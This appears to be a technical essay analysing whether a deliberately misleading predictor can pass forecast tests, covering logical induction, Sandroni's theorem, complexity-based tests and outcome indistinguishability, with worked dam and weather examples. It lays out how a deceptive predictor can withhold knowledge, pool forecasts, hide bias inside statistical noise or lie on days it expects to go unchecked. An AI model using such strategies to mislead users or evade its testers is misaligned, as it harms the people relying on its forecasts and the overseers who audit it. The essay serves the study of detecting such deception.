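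Calibration is a weak requirement by itself. Garrabrant and colleagues point out that a reasoner whose 80 percent predictions come true too rarely can improve its calibration by also reporting 80 percent for some statements it is sure are true. Unbiasedness is stronger because it applies to every efficient selection rule, including rules that ignore the price and sort questions by topic or date. But a predictor can still use this trick when no efficient rule can separate the statements it is sure of from the others.

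### One hundred questions

Suppose a predictor has to price 100 questions, 30 of which have the answer yes. The predictor has identified those 30, but no trader that the tester has enough computing power to run can distinguish them from the other 70.

If 30 of the 100 claims are true and the predictor reports 0.3 for each, a trader that buys one share in every claim pays 30 and collects 30. A trader that buys fewer shares can't choose them in a way that improves its odds, so about 30 percent of its shares will still pay out, and the predictor loses nothing on average.

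Now suppose the predictor reports 0 for the 70 false statements and 0.3 for the 30 true ones. A trader can profit by buying nothing at prices up to 0.1, a full share at 0.2 or above, and a proportional fraction in between, which makes its orders continuous. It buys one share of each true statement for a total of 9 and collects 30, a gain of 21. It doesn't need to know anything about the questions, because every true statement has a higher price than every false one.

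A single gain of 21 is not exploitation. But if the predictor does the same with batch after batch, and each batch settles before the next begins, the trader's gains grow without limit while it never has more than 9 at stake, which is exploitation.

Other misstatements fail too. The trader gains 10 by buying everything if the predictor reports 0.2 for every statement, or by selling everything if it reports 0.4. A trader can exploit even small differences between reports. If the predictor reports 0.31 for the true statements and 0.29 for the false ones, a trader that buys only above 0.30 gains 20.7.

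The theorems match this arithmetic if the batches continue forever. When every price is 0.3, no efficient selection rule can pick out statements that are true more than 30 percent of the time, so the sequence is pseudorandom and the price must tend to 0.3. When the predictor reports 0 and 0.3, the rule "select prices above 0.15" picks out only true statements, and their average price is 0.3. The sequence is then no longer pseudorandom relative to these prices, but the unbiasedness theorem applies, and a logical inductor cannot sustain this gap between average price and frequency of truth.

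The predictor may report 1 for the true statements and 0 for the false ones. It may also reveal only part of what it knows, for instance by reporting 1 for ten of the true statements and 20/90, or about 0.22, for the other 90 statements, of which 20 are true. But in the long run it cannot report prices that disagree with the frequency of truth in a group that an efficient trader can pick out.

In the long run, the predictor can therefore distort its prices on settled questions only by withholding knowledge. It can report what a less informed forecaster would report, but it can't keep pushing the prices in a direction that the tester could bet against.

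A general way to withhold knowledge is for the predictor to run Garrabrant and colleagues' algorithm for the traders that the tester has enough computing power to run, publish the resulting prices, and keep everything else it knows out of the calculation. These prices meet the criterion for those traders by construction. An ignorant predictor running the same algorithm would publish the same prices, so no bet can distinguish the two. This method takes a lot of computation, because the predictor has to run the algorithm in addition to acquiring the knowledge it hides.

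### What withheld knowledge can do to a user

Withholding information can do as much harm as making a false statement. Suppose the 100 questions are about whether each of 100 dams will leak, and the predictor has enough information to identify the 30 that will. A leak costs the owner 1 and repairing a dam in advance costs 0.4, so the owner repairs every dam with a reported leak probability of at least 0.4. If the predictor reports 0.3 for every dam, the owner repairs none and loses 30. If its reports identified the 30 dams that will leak, the owner would repair only those and spend 12.

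A distorter with the goal of selling repairs could instead combine the 30 bad dams with 45 sound ones and report 0.4 for all 75, then report 0 for the remaining 25. Both reports are accurate on average, since 40 percent of the 75 dams are bad and none of the 25 are. The owner now pays for 75 repairs, of which 45 are useless, at a total cost of 30. A trader that cannot tell the bad dams from the sound ones within the group of 75 has no profitable bet.

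In *Calibrated Forecasting and Persuasion*, Jain and Perchet (2024) analyse this strategy for a forecaster who knows the true probabilities and faces a calibration test. They assume that the process is stationary and ergodic, which roughly means that its statistics don't drift and can be learned from long-run averages. Under this assumption, a forecaster can pass the test in the long run with a given distribution of forecasts exactly when it could produce that distribution by pooling truthful forecasts and reporting the average of each pool. They also show that if the penalty for failing the test is large enough, the forecaster's best long-run payoff equals the payoff in a standard model of persuasion, in which a sender commits in advance to a rule for revealing information.

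In one example, each day's weather matches the previous day's with probability 0.8. A truthful forecaster reports an 80 percent chance of rain after a wet day and 20 percent after a dry one. A strategic forecaster can mix these cases and report 60 and 40 percent instead. Over ten days, it rains on three of the five days with a 60 percent forecast and two of the five with a 40 percent forecast, matching the forecasts, so the strategic forecaster passes, while one who exaggerates to 100 and 0 percent fails.

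The result covers calibration tests, but a logical inductor faces much more demanding traders. A trader that uses yesterday's weather could easily beat the strategic forecaster. For its reports of 60 and 40 percent to be right on average, the forecaster has to report 60 percent after two-thirds of wet days and 40 percent after the other third. The average price after a wet day is then about 0.53, but it rains the next day 80 percent of the time, so a trader that buys a share after every wet day gains about 0.27 per share on average.

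A predictor can therefore withhold only knowledge that the tester's traders cannot compute, so it can withhold less from a tester with more computing power. Suppose a tester with a larger budget could identify ten of the 30 true statements. If the predictor still reported 0.3 for everything, the tester would buy those ten and gain 7. To prevent this, the predictor has to report 1 for those ten and about 0.22 for the other 90. The tester then has better forecasts for those 90, although it still has no evidence that the predictor is hiding anything.

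### The missing deadline

A distorter could lie for longer than anyone will be around to check and still be a logical inductor, because all of these prohibitions apply only in the long run. Garrabrant and colleagues say that a logical inductor learns a pattern "in a timely manner" if the price of the nth sentence is close to the right value on day n for all sufficiently large n, but they put no limit on how large n has to be. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) also notes that the theory gives no effective estimates of how much computation a reasoner will need for various tasks.

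This objection seems correct, and it means the theorems cannot certify any actual predictor after a finite number of questions. A guarantee after a fixed number of bets requires a different definition, such as outcome indistinguishability. But a related theory gives some finite bounds.

*A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) replaces the market with an agent that faces a sequence of decisions. In each round the agent chooses an option, estimates its reward, then receives a reward between 0 and 1. It can draw on a list of *hypotheses*, each of which provides a recommended option and a promised reward every round.

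The criterion has two parts. In the long run, the agent's average estimate must not exceed its average reward. And if a hypothesis keeps predicting a higher reward than the agent estimates, the agent must keep testing it by following its recommendation. The agent may keep rejecting the hypothesis only if the rewards from those tests fall further and further short of the hypothesis's predictions.

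For example, suppose in each round the agent can take a known payment x or bet on a distant binary digit of π, where the bet pays 1 if the digit is 1 and 0 otherwise. If the agent cannot predict the digits better than chance, the criterion requires it to learn to bet when x is below 1/2 and take the payment when x is above 1/2. More generally, if an efficient program can identify an option that guarantees a given reward, the agent must do at least that well on average in the long run.

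The criterion is also asymptotic, but Oesterheld and colleagues construct an agent that meets it, and their proof contains a bound that holds after any number of rounds. The agent holds an auction in each round. Every hypothesis bids the reward it promises, up to its current wealth. The highest bidder pays its bid, chooses the option and receives the reward. All hypotheses start with no wealth and receive a small allowance each round.

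A hypothesis that promises too much loses wealth each time it wins. Its wealth can't fall below zero, so its winning bids can't exceed its rewards by more, in total, than the allowance it has received. Adding up these limits over all hypotheses gives a limit on the agent's total overestimation. One allowance that Oesterheld and colleagues suggest gives hypothesis i 1/(n × i²) in round n. With this allowance, over the first 1,000 rounds, the agent's average overestimation is at most about 0.012, and hypothesis 10 can overpromise by no more than 0.075 in total.

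If the advisers are predictors, this limits how long a distorter can profit from exaggerated promises. But the allowance must be large enough for honest hypotheses to win auctions. If the winning bid stays at 0.5, hypothesis 10 must accumulate 0.5 before it can win its first auction. The table compares the suggested allowance with a more generous one that also meets the proof's conditions.

| Allowance to hypothesis i in round n | Limit on average overestimation after 1,000 rounds | Rounds until hypothesis 10 can bid 0.5 |
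|---|---|---|
| 1/(n × i²) | 0.012 | about 3 × 10²¹ |
| 1/(√n × i²) | 0.10 | about 660 |

The larger allowance lets hypothesis 10 be tested within a reasonable time, but it also lets bad hypotheses overpromise by about eight times as much.

The agent needs only slightly more computing power than its hypotheses. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that if the hypotheses run in time proportional to some function g(t) in round t, the agent cannot run within the same limit, except in trivial cases. But it can run in time g(t) × q(t), where q may grow as slowly as one likes. The agent does this by adding new hypotheses to the auction very slowly, which delays the tests.

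These bounds do not carry over to a logical inductor's prices. Oesterheld and colleagues leave open whether a modified criterion could imply coherence properties like those of logical induction. Their bound on overestimation is specific to their construction and does not limit underestimates. It requires a reward in every round, so it does not cover questions that never settle, and it can still permit a single overestimate at a decisive moment.

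A hypothesis that withholds knowledge also passes here. Oesterheld and colleagues mention one that faces an option worth 1/3 and another worth 2/3, recommends the first, and accurately promises 1/3. It never loses wealth in the auction for this, because the agent receives the promised amount. The agent does better only if another hypothesis on its list recommends the second option and has enough wealth to outbid this one.

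## Forecast tests that an ignorant forecaster can pass

Logical induction gives no guarantee about any fixed number of questions. Economists have studied tests that end on a fixed day, but they worry about an *impostor*, a forecaster that knows nothing about what it is forecasting and chooses its numbers only to pass. A distorter differs from an impostor because it has an honest estimate and misreports it. But a distorter can always ignore what it knows and do what an impostor does, so it can pass any test that an impostor can.

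### What the test must do

*Calibration* (Foster and Vohra, 2011) starts with a forecaster who gives a probability of rain each day. After n days the tester has n forecasts and n outcomes. A *test* is a rule that turns this record into a pass or a fail. Economists call the process that produces the weather "Nature", and it may be any probability distribution over sequences of n wet and dry days. An *expert* knows this distribution and each day reports the true probability of rain given the weather so far.

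A test *passes the truth* with probability 1 − ε if an expert passes with at least that probability under every possible nature. An impostor *ignorantly passes* with probability 1 − ε if it passes with at least that probability on each of the 2ⁿ possible sequences. The probability in the second definition comes only from the impostor's random choice of forecasts. The tester wants a test that passes the truth and that no impostor can ignorantly pass.

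### Calibration by coin toss

An expert will almost certainly pass a calibration test over a long enough period. Foster and Vohra proved in 1998 that an impostor can also pass it, on every sequence, if it may randomize its forecasts. *A nonmanipulable test* (2009) restates this result in general terms.

A crude version shows how this works. Suppose the forecaster may say only 25 or 75 percent, and the test allows an error of 25 percentage points. At least half of the 75-percent days must then be wet, and at most half of the 25-percent days. The impostor keeps track of two numbers:

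- The *shortfall* is half the number of 75-percent days, minus the number of them that were wet.
- The *excess* is the number of wet days among the 25-percent days, minus half the number of those days.

If there is no shortfall, the impostor forecasts 75 percent. If there is no excess, it forecasts 25 percent. If both are positive, it forecasts 25 percent with probability shortfall/(shortfall + excess), and otherwise 75 percent.

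Suppose it rained on 7 of the 20 days with a 75 percent forecast and on 11 of the 20 days with a 25 percent forecast. Compared with 10 wet days, half of each group, the first group has a shortfall of 3 and the second an excess of 1, so the impostor forecasts 25 percent with probability 3/4. If it rains, the excess rises by 0.5 with probability 3/4 and the shortfall falls by 0.5 with probability 1/4. If it stays dry, the excess falls and the shortfall rises by the same amounts, with the same probabilities. Either way, the sum of the squares of the shortfall and excess rises from 10 to an expected 10.25.

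If we count a negative shortfall or excess as zero, this sum rises by at most 0.25 a day on average, whatever the weather. After 10,000 days its expected value is at most 2,500, so neither the shortfall nor the excess is likely to be much above 50, or 0.5% of the days. The impostor has learned nothing about the weather, so its forecasts are useless for planning. Similar rules exist for any finer set of forecasts.

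The method requires the weather to be independent of the day's coin toss. If it rained whenever the impostor said 25 percent and stayed dry whenever it said 75 percent, one of the two numbers would grow every day. A Reality that reacts to forecasts in this way also defeats deterministic forecasters, and a predictor whose users act on its answers may well face something similar.

Economists then tried stricter versions of calibration. *Outcome Indistinguishability* (Dwork, Kim and colleagues, 2020) mentions tests that require calibration separately on odd days, on prime-numbered days, or on days that follow exactly 40 days of rain. An ignorant forecaster who randomises can pass these tests too, even when a test combines infinitely many such rules.

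### Sandroni's theorem

Sandroni (2003), in *The reproducible properties of correct forecasts*, proved that an ignorant forecaster can pass other tests besides calibration. If a test ends after a fixed number of days and has probability 1 − ε of passing a forecaster who knows the true probabilities, then an ignorant forecaster can also pass it with probability 1 − ε. The theorem makes no other assumption about the test's criteria.

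The proof treats the test as a game between the forecaster, who tries to pass, and nature, an imaginary opponent that tries to make the forecaster fail.

1. Suppose nature has to move first and announce its probability distribution over the 2ⁿ sequences. The forecaster can then work out the true probabilities and report them. The test passes the truth, so the forecaster passes with probability at least 1 − ε, whichever distribution nature announced.
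2. Now suppose the forecaster has to move first and announce its strategy, including the odds with which it will randomise. This looks much worse, because nature can look for the sequence on which the strategy does badly.
3. By the minimax theorem, the order makes no difference in a game of this kind if both sides may randomise. The forecaster can guarantee the same probability of passing when it moves first as when it moves second. (Sandroni uses a version by Ky Fan that allows for the infinitely many probabilities a forecaster could report.)
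4. Some randomised strategy therefore passes with probability at least 1 − ε against every distribution. This includes the distributions that put all their weight on one sequence, so the strategy passes on every sequence.

A one-day test shows why the forecaster has to randomise. Suppose a forecast of 0.5 or more passes only if it rains, and a lower forecast passes only if it stays dry.

| Forecast | It rains | It stays dry |
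|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | pass | fail |
| 0.4 | fail | pass |

An expert who knows that the chance of rain is p passes with probability p or 1 − p, whichever is larger, so the test passes the truth with probability at least 0.5. Any fixed forecast fails on one of the two outcomes, but an impostor who chooses between 0.6 and 0.4 by tossing a coin passes half the time whether or not it rains, which is all the theorem guarantees.

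If the real chance of rain is 0.9, an expert passes this test 90 percent of the time, while the impostor still passes only half the time. The tester cannot use this difference to tell them apart, because an expert would also pass only half the time if the chance of rain were 0.5. Dwork and colleagues describe the forecaster as competing with the hypothetical nature under which an expert is least likely to pass, rather than with actual nature.

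### Ways around the theorem

The tester can screen out ignorant forecasters if it has reason to rule out some natures in advance. Suppose it knows that the chance of rain each day is either 0.1 or 0.9, in a pattern only an expert knows. It can require forecasts above 0.5 on rainy days and below 0.5 on dry days, for at least 80 of 100 days. An expert passes more than 99.9 percent of the time. If the pattern is as irregular as a series of coin tosses, an ignorant forecaster gets about 50 days right and almost never passes.

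The minimax proof fails here at its first step. Nature could announce that it will toss a coin each day to choose between probabilities of 0.1 and 0.9. A truthful forecaster that knew only this would have to report 0.5, and the test was not designed to pass such a forecaster. Sandroni's theorem thus depends heavily on the requirement that an expert pass under every nature. A tester with solid background knowledge of the subject is in a better position, though it has to trust that knowledge.

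Running a test for longer doesn't by itself stop an ignorant forecaster from passing. Shmaya proved that such a forecaster can pass even a test that runs forever, if the test uses only forecasts and outcomes and belongs to a very broad mathematical class (the Borel tests).

Other economists found tests that no impostor can pass. These tests require the forecaster to hand over a complete theory before the first day, with a forecast for every history that might occur. The tester can then also check what the forecaster would have said if the weather had been different. A tester can do something similar with a software predictor by asking it the same question with different invented histories. However, an impostor can still delay failing these tests past any date fixed in advance. The four steps above also work when the forecaster's move is to submit a whole theory.

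### Impostors with limited computing power

Sandroni's proof shows that a strategy exists but doesn't give a practical way to find it. The game has 2ⁿ sequences, so checking them all quickly becomes impractical as n grows. Hu and Shmaya (2013) point out in *Expressible inspections* that a test, like a contract, must be computable to be usable. An impostor's strategy must be computable for the same reason.

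In *The Complexity of Forecast Testing*, Fortnow and Vohra (2009) asked how much computation an ignorant forecaster needs to pass a test. They describe a test that runs in *linear time*, meaning that its number of steps grows in proportion to the length of the record. They also describe a way of generating the data for which any ignorant forecaster that passes the test must be able to solve computationally hard problems. They gave proofs in an earlier version (Fortnow and Vohra, 2006).

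A tester with somewhat more computing time than any given impostor can catch that impostor. For a deterministic impostor, the tester runs the impostor's program and builds a special sequence by choosing, each day, an outcome to which the impostor gives a probability of at most 1/2. After seven days, the impostor has given this sequence a probability of at most 1/128. The tester fails a forecaster only if the special sequence occurs and the forecaster had given it a probability below 0.01. An expert fails less than 1 percent of the time, because it can fail only when a sequence occurs whose true probability was below 0.01. But if nature always produces the special sequence, the impostor is certain to fail.

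This does not contradict Sandroni's result, because a different impostor could work out the special sequence and give it a probability of one half from the start. That impostor would need more computing time than the first, and the tester could respond with a slower test designed to catch it.

The factoring test is more striking, because it is fast and yet seems to defeat every efficient impostor at once. The tester reads the sequence of wet and dry days as a string of binary digits that encodes a number followed by a list of possible prime factors. The test then has three steps:

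1. If the list is not the correct factorisation of the number, everyone passes.
2. If it is correct, the tester multiplies together the forecaster's probabilities for the digits that came after the number. This gives the probability that the forecaster assigned to the correct factors once it had seen the number.
3. If that probability is below ε, the forecaster fails. Otherwise it passes.

An expert fails with probability below ε, for the same reason as before. An impostor has to pass on every sequence, including one in which a 600-digit number is followed by its factors. It must therefore give the correct factors a probability of at least ε once it has seen the number. Anyone could then factor a number by giving it to the impostor, generating the remaining digits at random from its forecasts, and checking the result by multiplication. If ε is 0.01, 500 attempts would find the factors more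 than 99 percent of the time. No one knows an efficient method of factoring large numbers on an ordinary computer, and many cryptographic systems rely on there being none.

Fortnow and Vohra strengthen this with a test based on interactive proofs, in which a powerful prover convinces a weaker verifier by answering its random challenges. The sequence of outcomes encodes their exchange. Once the challenges are known, the verifier would usually accept only one series of answers. An ignorant forecaster that passes must give those answers a reasonable probability, so it could answer the challenges in the prover's place. It could then solve every problem that a computer can solve with polynomial memory and unlimited time, a class thought to include problems much harder than factoring. They conclude that Sandroni's theorem may have little relevance to practical forecasting algorithms.

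### When nature is efficient too

In *Can theories be tested?*, Chung, Lui and Pass (2013) seem to reach the opposite conclusion. They call a test *complete* if a forecaster that knows nature's distribution passes it with high probability. They prove that if nature runs in polynomial time, a polynomial-time forecaster that knows nothing about the distribution can pass every complete polynomial-time test with high probability.

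Fortnow and Vohra remark that the factoring test still works if nature picks two large primes at random and outputs their product followed by the primes. A short, fast program can do this without factoring anything, because it chose the factors first. So the objection that Fortnow and Vohra used natures that already contain the answers to hard problems doesn't quite settle the matter.

We can reconcile the two theorems by looking at what an expert has to compute. Once the product has appeared, the true probability of the correct factors is 1. Fortnow and Vohra's expert reports this probability however hard it is to compute. But a forecaster that has only nature's program and the product would have to factor the product to find that probability. So nature can be efficient in this sense and still be extremely hard to forecast.

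*Learning with Simulators* (Voitovych, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) gives another example of the same gap. The paper is about learning to label data rather than forecast tests, but it includes a distribution that a program can efficiently sample from start to finish, though no program can efficiently continue a sample from a given beginning. This holds if one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Multiplying two primes is the usual candidate.

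Chung and colleagues' theorem would avoid the conflict under either of two readings. If "nature runs in polynomial time" means that each outcome can be generated efficiently from the visible history alone, the theorem does not cover the nature that picks primes, because its outcomes depend on hidden earlier choices. If completeness requires an expert with limited computing power to pass, the factoring test is not complete, because an efficient expert would fail it. This reconciliation is an inference from the two statements, but some explanation of this kind seems necessary if factoring is hard.

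An impostor does well when true probabilities are quick to compute. Suppose nature runs one of 1,000 known programs, and the impostor can quickly compute the chance of rain under each. The impostor forecasts as if the program had been picked uniformly at random, updating on the weather each day and reporting the resulting probability. If the program really had been picked that way, these forecasts would be the true probabilities, and a test with ε equal to one in a million would fail them with probability at most one in a million. That probability is an average over the 1,000 programs, with equal weight on each, so under any single program the impostor fails with probability at most 1,000 times as large, or one in a thousand.

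This simple method is useless for a test with ε equal to 0.01, because multiplying by 1,000 gives a bound above 1. The impostor then has to solve the minimax game to get better odds. *A Uniform Min Max Theorem* describes Freund and Schapire's method for solving such a game approximately when a player can quickly find a good reply to any mixture of its opponent's strategies. The number of replies the method needs grows with the logarithm of the number of opposing strategies, divided by the square of the permitted error. For 1,000 programs and an error of 0.1, this is on the order of 700 replies. In the forecasting game, the good reply to a mixture of programs is just to report the mixture's probabilities.

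An efficient impostor of this kind may still need much more time than the test. If the tester is restricted to n² steps, the impostor might take n⁵, and both would still run in polynomial time. Fortnow and Vohra's first result shows that the impostor cannot, in general, pass in less time than the tester takes.

### From ignorance to distortion

Sandroni's theorem means that when a distorter has enough computing power, its passing a finite test of this general kind is no evidence that it is honest. But the distorter's position differs from an impostor's in two ways, only one of which helps it.

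Tests like Fortnow and Vohra's measure whether a forecaster has knowledge, but not whether it reports that knowledge honestly. Their hard problems are obstacles only to a forecaster that doesn't know the answers, so a distorter that knows the primes can report them correctly, pass the factoring test, and then lie about the dam. The factoring test passes every forecaster on any record that doesn't encode a correct factorisation, so it doesn't check forecasts of leaks. It can also fail an honest predictor that lacks the computing power to factor.

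An impostor only needs to pass, so it can take its forecasts from the randomised strategy, but a distorter also tries to influence what people expect. In the crude calibration test, a distorter trying to make people expect dry weather might forecast a 25 percent chance of rain every day. If it rains on 60 percent of days, its excess after 1,000 days is about 100, whereas the randomised strategy would usually keep it below about 30. The distorter fails any test strict enough to detect the difference.

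The minimax proof also doesn't show that a forecaster can pass while steering its forecasts. Suppose the forecaster wins only if it passes and also reports 0.10 for the dam. If nature moves first and announces a true probability of 0.30, the truthful reply passes the test but doesn't win, so the first step of the proof fails. Whether the distorter can win then depends on the details of the test.

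A distorter can always do some steering, because a test that honest forecasters pass has to tolerate bad luck. Suppose 1,000 unrelated dams each have a 0.30 chance of leaking, and the tester fails any forecaster whose expected number of leaks is more than three standard deviations from the actual number. A distorter that reports 0.29 for every dam expects 290 leaks and passes if there are between 247 and 333. With true probabilities of 0.30, this happens about 99 percent of the time, hardly less often than for an honest forecaster. The bias a distorter can hide this way shrinks roughly with the square root of the number of settled questions, so four times as many dams would halve it. Even with a million settled questions, the tester could still miss one large lie about an important dam.

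### Published, secret and late tests

In all these results, the impostor knows the test and can design its strategy around it. The tester might hope to do better by keeping the test secret.

Keeping the choice of test secret helps little against an ignorant forecaster with unlimited computing power. Suppose the tester draws its test at random from a list, and the forecaster knows the list and the odds but not the result of the draw. The draw and the chosen test together form a randomised test that an expert who knows the true probabilities is likely to pass, so by the minimax argument the ignorant forecaster can pass it too. Even without knowing the odds, the forecaster can prepare for every test on the list. For example, if there are 50 tests and each fails an expert at most once in a thousand times, an expert passes all 50 with probability at least 0.95. By Sandroni's theorem, an ignorant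 forecaster can do the same.

Secrecy about the test matters more when computing power is limited, because the forecaster may be unable to prepare for every test on the list, just as a predictor may be unable to run every trader in a class. Secrecy also makes steering riskier. A distorter that knows the tester will check only even-numbered days can safely lie on odd-numbered days. If the tester instead tosses a coin to choose between odd and even days after the forecasts are made, each lie has a one-half chance of falling on a day the tester checks. Even so, work in cryptography suggests that someone who trains a model can plant hidden behaviour in it that no efficient test of its answers is likely to detect.

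A tester that invents its test after seeing the whole record has the opposite problem, since it can fail anybody. Suppose an honest forecaster correctly gives a 50 percent chance of rain on each of 20 days. Any exact sequence of wet and dry days then has a probability of about one in a million. The rule "fail if exactly this sequence occurs" will almost always pass the honest forecaster if the tester fixes the sequence in advance, but is certain to fail them if the tester chooses it afterwards.

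The tester can get most of the advantage of moving last by fixing a list of tests beforehand and choosing from it later. Each test then has to be more lenient than it would be if used alone. If the tester searches 1,000 patterns for signs of distortion, it will fail an honest forecaster at most 1 percent of the time as long as each pattern alone would do so at most once in 100,000 times. A longer list covers more kinds of distortion, but the tester then needs stronger evidence for any one of them.

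## Outcome indistinguishability: how much distortion a limited tester can miss

Once a tester has fixed its list of tests, a distorter passes as long as none of them detects its false answers. *Outcome indistinguishability*, a standard for predictors that Dwork and colleagues introduced, can be used to calculate how false those answers can be. They had medical and judicial risk scores in mind rather than predictors that mislead on purpose, so the conclusions about distorters are again inferences.

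### Real and simulated outcomes

Suppose a tester receives the engineering file of a dam drawn at random from a large collection, with a note on whether the dam leaked. The tester has to tell whether the note records what really happened or comes from a simulation in which the dam leaks with exactly the probability that the predictor reported.

A *distinguisher* is a program that reads the file and the note and outputs 0 or 1. Its *advantage* is the gap between how often it outputs 1 on real notes and how often it does so on simulated ones. A predictor is outcome indistinguishable to within ε for a class of distinguishers if, for every distinguisher A in the class,

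|Pr(A outputs 1 on a real note) − Pr(A outputs 1 on a simulated note)| ≤ ε.

The true probabilities always meet this standard, because real and simulated notes then follow the same distribution. Some very inaccurate probabilities meet it too. In an example adapted from Dwork and colleagues, half the dams are certain to leak and half are certain not to, but no efficient program can guess which is which better than chance. A predictor that reports 0.5 for every dam passes, although each report is off by 0.5. A distorter that knows which dams will leak also passes if it reports 0.5 for all of them.

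The forecast tests in Sandroni's theorem had to pass a truthful forecaster under every possible nature. A distinguisher is only used to compare the predictor's simulated outcomes with real ones, so its 0 and 1 don't mean "fail" and "pass". For example, a distinguisher that sees many dams at once might output 1 more often the closer the leak rates of earth and concrete dams are. This would be a bad test, because it would often fail a truthful forecaster in a world where the rates differ. But it is a good distinguisher if the real rates are equal and the simulated ones are not.

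### Every distinguisher is a bet

For any given dam, a distinguisher can respond to the note in three ways. If it outputs 1 for a leak and 0 for no leak, it acts like a trader buying one share in a leak. If it does the reverse, it acts like a trader selling one share. If it gives the same output either way, it acts like a trader who places no bet. A distinguisher that uses randomness can also act like a trader buying or selling a fraction of a share.

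Let f(x) be the number of shares bought on question x, between −1 and 1, and let d(x) be the reported probability minus the true one. The expected profit on a share is the true probability minus the price, or −d(x). Averaged over the questions,

expected profit = −E[f(x) d(x)].

Dwork and colleagues derive the same expression for a distinguisher's advantage. Noarov and Roth (2026), in *Optimal Deterministic Multicalibration and Omniprediction*, use it directly as their definition. A distortion passes if −E[f(x) d(x)] stays between −ε and ε for every bet f that the tester can afford. (The tester can turn a loss into a profit by reversing the bet.)

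A large distortion can therefore go undetected if it isn't correlated with any bet that the tester has enough computing power to make. But if the distorter reports 0.01 too little for every dam, a trader that buys everything gains 0.01 per dam, which is enough to detect even this small distortion if ε is 0.005.

Lies about a small group of questions are also hard to catch, because the formula averages over all questions. With ε at 0.01, the distorter can report any probabilities on 1 percent of them. To keep the average error to at most α in a group that makes up a share γ of all questions, Dwork and colleagues set ε to α × γ. If the limit is 0.05 and the group makes up 1 percent of the questions, ε has to be 0.0005. With the same limit for a single dam out of a million, ε has to be 0.00000005.

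### Four levels of access

Dwork and colleagues imagine a medical board that audits a program for predicting whether patients will survive five years. They define four levels of access to the program:

- With *no access*, the board sees only patients' files and outcomes, real or simulated.
- With *sample access*, it also sees the program's prediction for each of these patients.
- With *oracle access*, it can ask the program about any other patient, including invented ones.
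- With *code access*, it can read the program itself.

With sample access, unlike no access, bets can depend on the stated price. Suppose every dam has a true leak probability of 0.5, and the predictor tosses a coin once for each dam to decide whether to report 0 or 1. In any large group that a simple rule can pick out from the files, about half the reports are 0 and half are 1. The average report is therefore about right, and bets based on the files alone gain almost nothing. A trader that sees the reported prices can buy at 0 and sell at 1, gaining 0.5 per dam on average.

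A distorter could use the same trick less obviously. If every dam has a true probability of 0.30, the distorter could report 0.10 to the owners it wants to mislead and 0.50 to an equal number of others. As long as no simple rule separates the two groups, a trader that cannot see prices gains nothing, while one that can see them gains 0.20 per dam.

A tester that bets using only the price can also miss distortion. Suppose half the dams are earth and leak with probability 0.5, and half are concrete and leak with probability 0.1. A predictor that reports 0.30 for every dam is perfectly calibrated, but a trader that buys shares only in earth dams gains 0.20 per share on average. Gopalan and Hu (2025) show in *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability* that the usual measure of calibration error equals the largest expected profit from bets that depend only on the price. They also point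 out that a medical predictor can look well calibrated overall but be wrong for patients with a particular history, if there are few such patients.

| What the bet may depend on | What it enforces | What can still pass |
|---|---|---|
| The file | *Multiaccuracy*: the average price is right in every group the tester can pick out | Prices too low for some members of a group and too high for others |
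| The price | Calibration: among questions with the same price, the event happens as often as stated | Prices too low on one topic and too high on another |
| Both | *Multicalibration*: calibration within every group the tester can pick out | Pooling of questions that the tester cannot tell apart |

Dwork and colleagues prove that no-access indistinguishability is essentially equivalent to multiaccuracy, and sample-access indistinguishability to multicalibration. In both cases, a distinguisher needs about as much computation as deciding whether a question belongs to a group. But multicalibration requires a much smaller ε, because it has to hold separately at each price. With prices rounded to m values, they set ε to α²γ/m, where α is the largest calibration error allowed and γ is the group's share of the questions. If α is 0.05, γ is 0.01 and m is 20, ε is 0.00000125, which is 1/400 of what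 multiaccuracy needs.

### How many settled bets the tester needs

The formula gives the average profit, but a real tester has to distinguish that profit from luck. Suppose a distorter understates the probability by 0.2 on 1 percent of questions and is honest on the rest. Assume each outcome has a standard deviation of 0.5, the largest possible for a yes-no question, and the tester acts only when its profit is more than three standard deviations above zero.

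If the average profit per bet is g, then n bets yield an expected profit of n × g with a standard deviation of 0.5 × √n. The expected profit reaches three standard deviations when

n = (3 × 0.5 / g)² = (1.5 / g)².

The tester might bet on every question, suspect a topic that makes up 10 percent of the questions and happens to contain all the distorted ones, or know exactly which questions are distorted.

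| Questions the tester buys | Average profit per bet | Settled bets needed | Random questions that must settle |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.002 | 562,500 | 562,500 |
| The 10 percent topic | 0.02 | about 5,600 | about 56,000 |
| Only the distorted ones | 0.2 | about 57 | about 5,600 |

Knowing exactly where to look reduces the number of bets a tester needs by a factor of about 10,000 if it can choose which questions to settle. If it has to wait for questions to settle at random, the reduction is only a factor of 100, because most of them will be irrelevant.

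All three strategies have the same expected profit of 0.002 per random question, because a bet that skips a question gains nothing on it. The narrower bets help because the skipped questions add no noise. An expected profit of 0.002 also means that the distorter meets the standard whenever ε is 0.002 or more, even against a tester that knows exactly which questions it lies about.

The table somewhat understates how many bets the tester needs to catch the distorter reliably. With the number listed, the tester's profit crosses the threshold only about half the time, because luck is as likely to lower the profit as to raise it. To catch the distorter about 98 percent of the time, the tester needs an expected profit of five standard deviations, which requires about 2.8 times as many bets.

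### Searching for the right bet

A tester that doesn't know which topic contains the lies can test many candidate topics on the same settled questions, but it then needs stronger evidence for each. With one topic, a threshold of three standard deviations gives a false alarm about once in 740 tests of an honest predictor. To keep this overall rate across 1,000 topics, the tester needs a threshold of about 4.7 standard deviations, which takes 2.4 times as many settled bets on the topic that contains the lies. For a million topics, it needs about 5.9 standard deviations and 3.9 times as many bets.

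The number of settled questions needed thus grows roughly with the logarithm of the number of candidate bets, but the computation grows much faster. Suppose a topic is the set of questions that have every feature on some list, and there are 40 features to choose from, which gives 2⁴⁰ topics, or about a trillion. The tester needs only about seven times as many settled questions as it would for one topic, but if it checks the topics one by one, it has to do about a trillion checks. More computing power therefore lets the tester check more bets against the same settled questions.

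There may be no general way to avoid this search. Dwork and colleagues note that finding a profitable bet in an arbitrary class is as hard as *agnostic learning*, finding the best rule in a class even if no rule in it fits the data well. Researchers consider agnostic learning very hard for many classes. For classes with a helpful structure, efficient learning methods may also find the bets.

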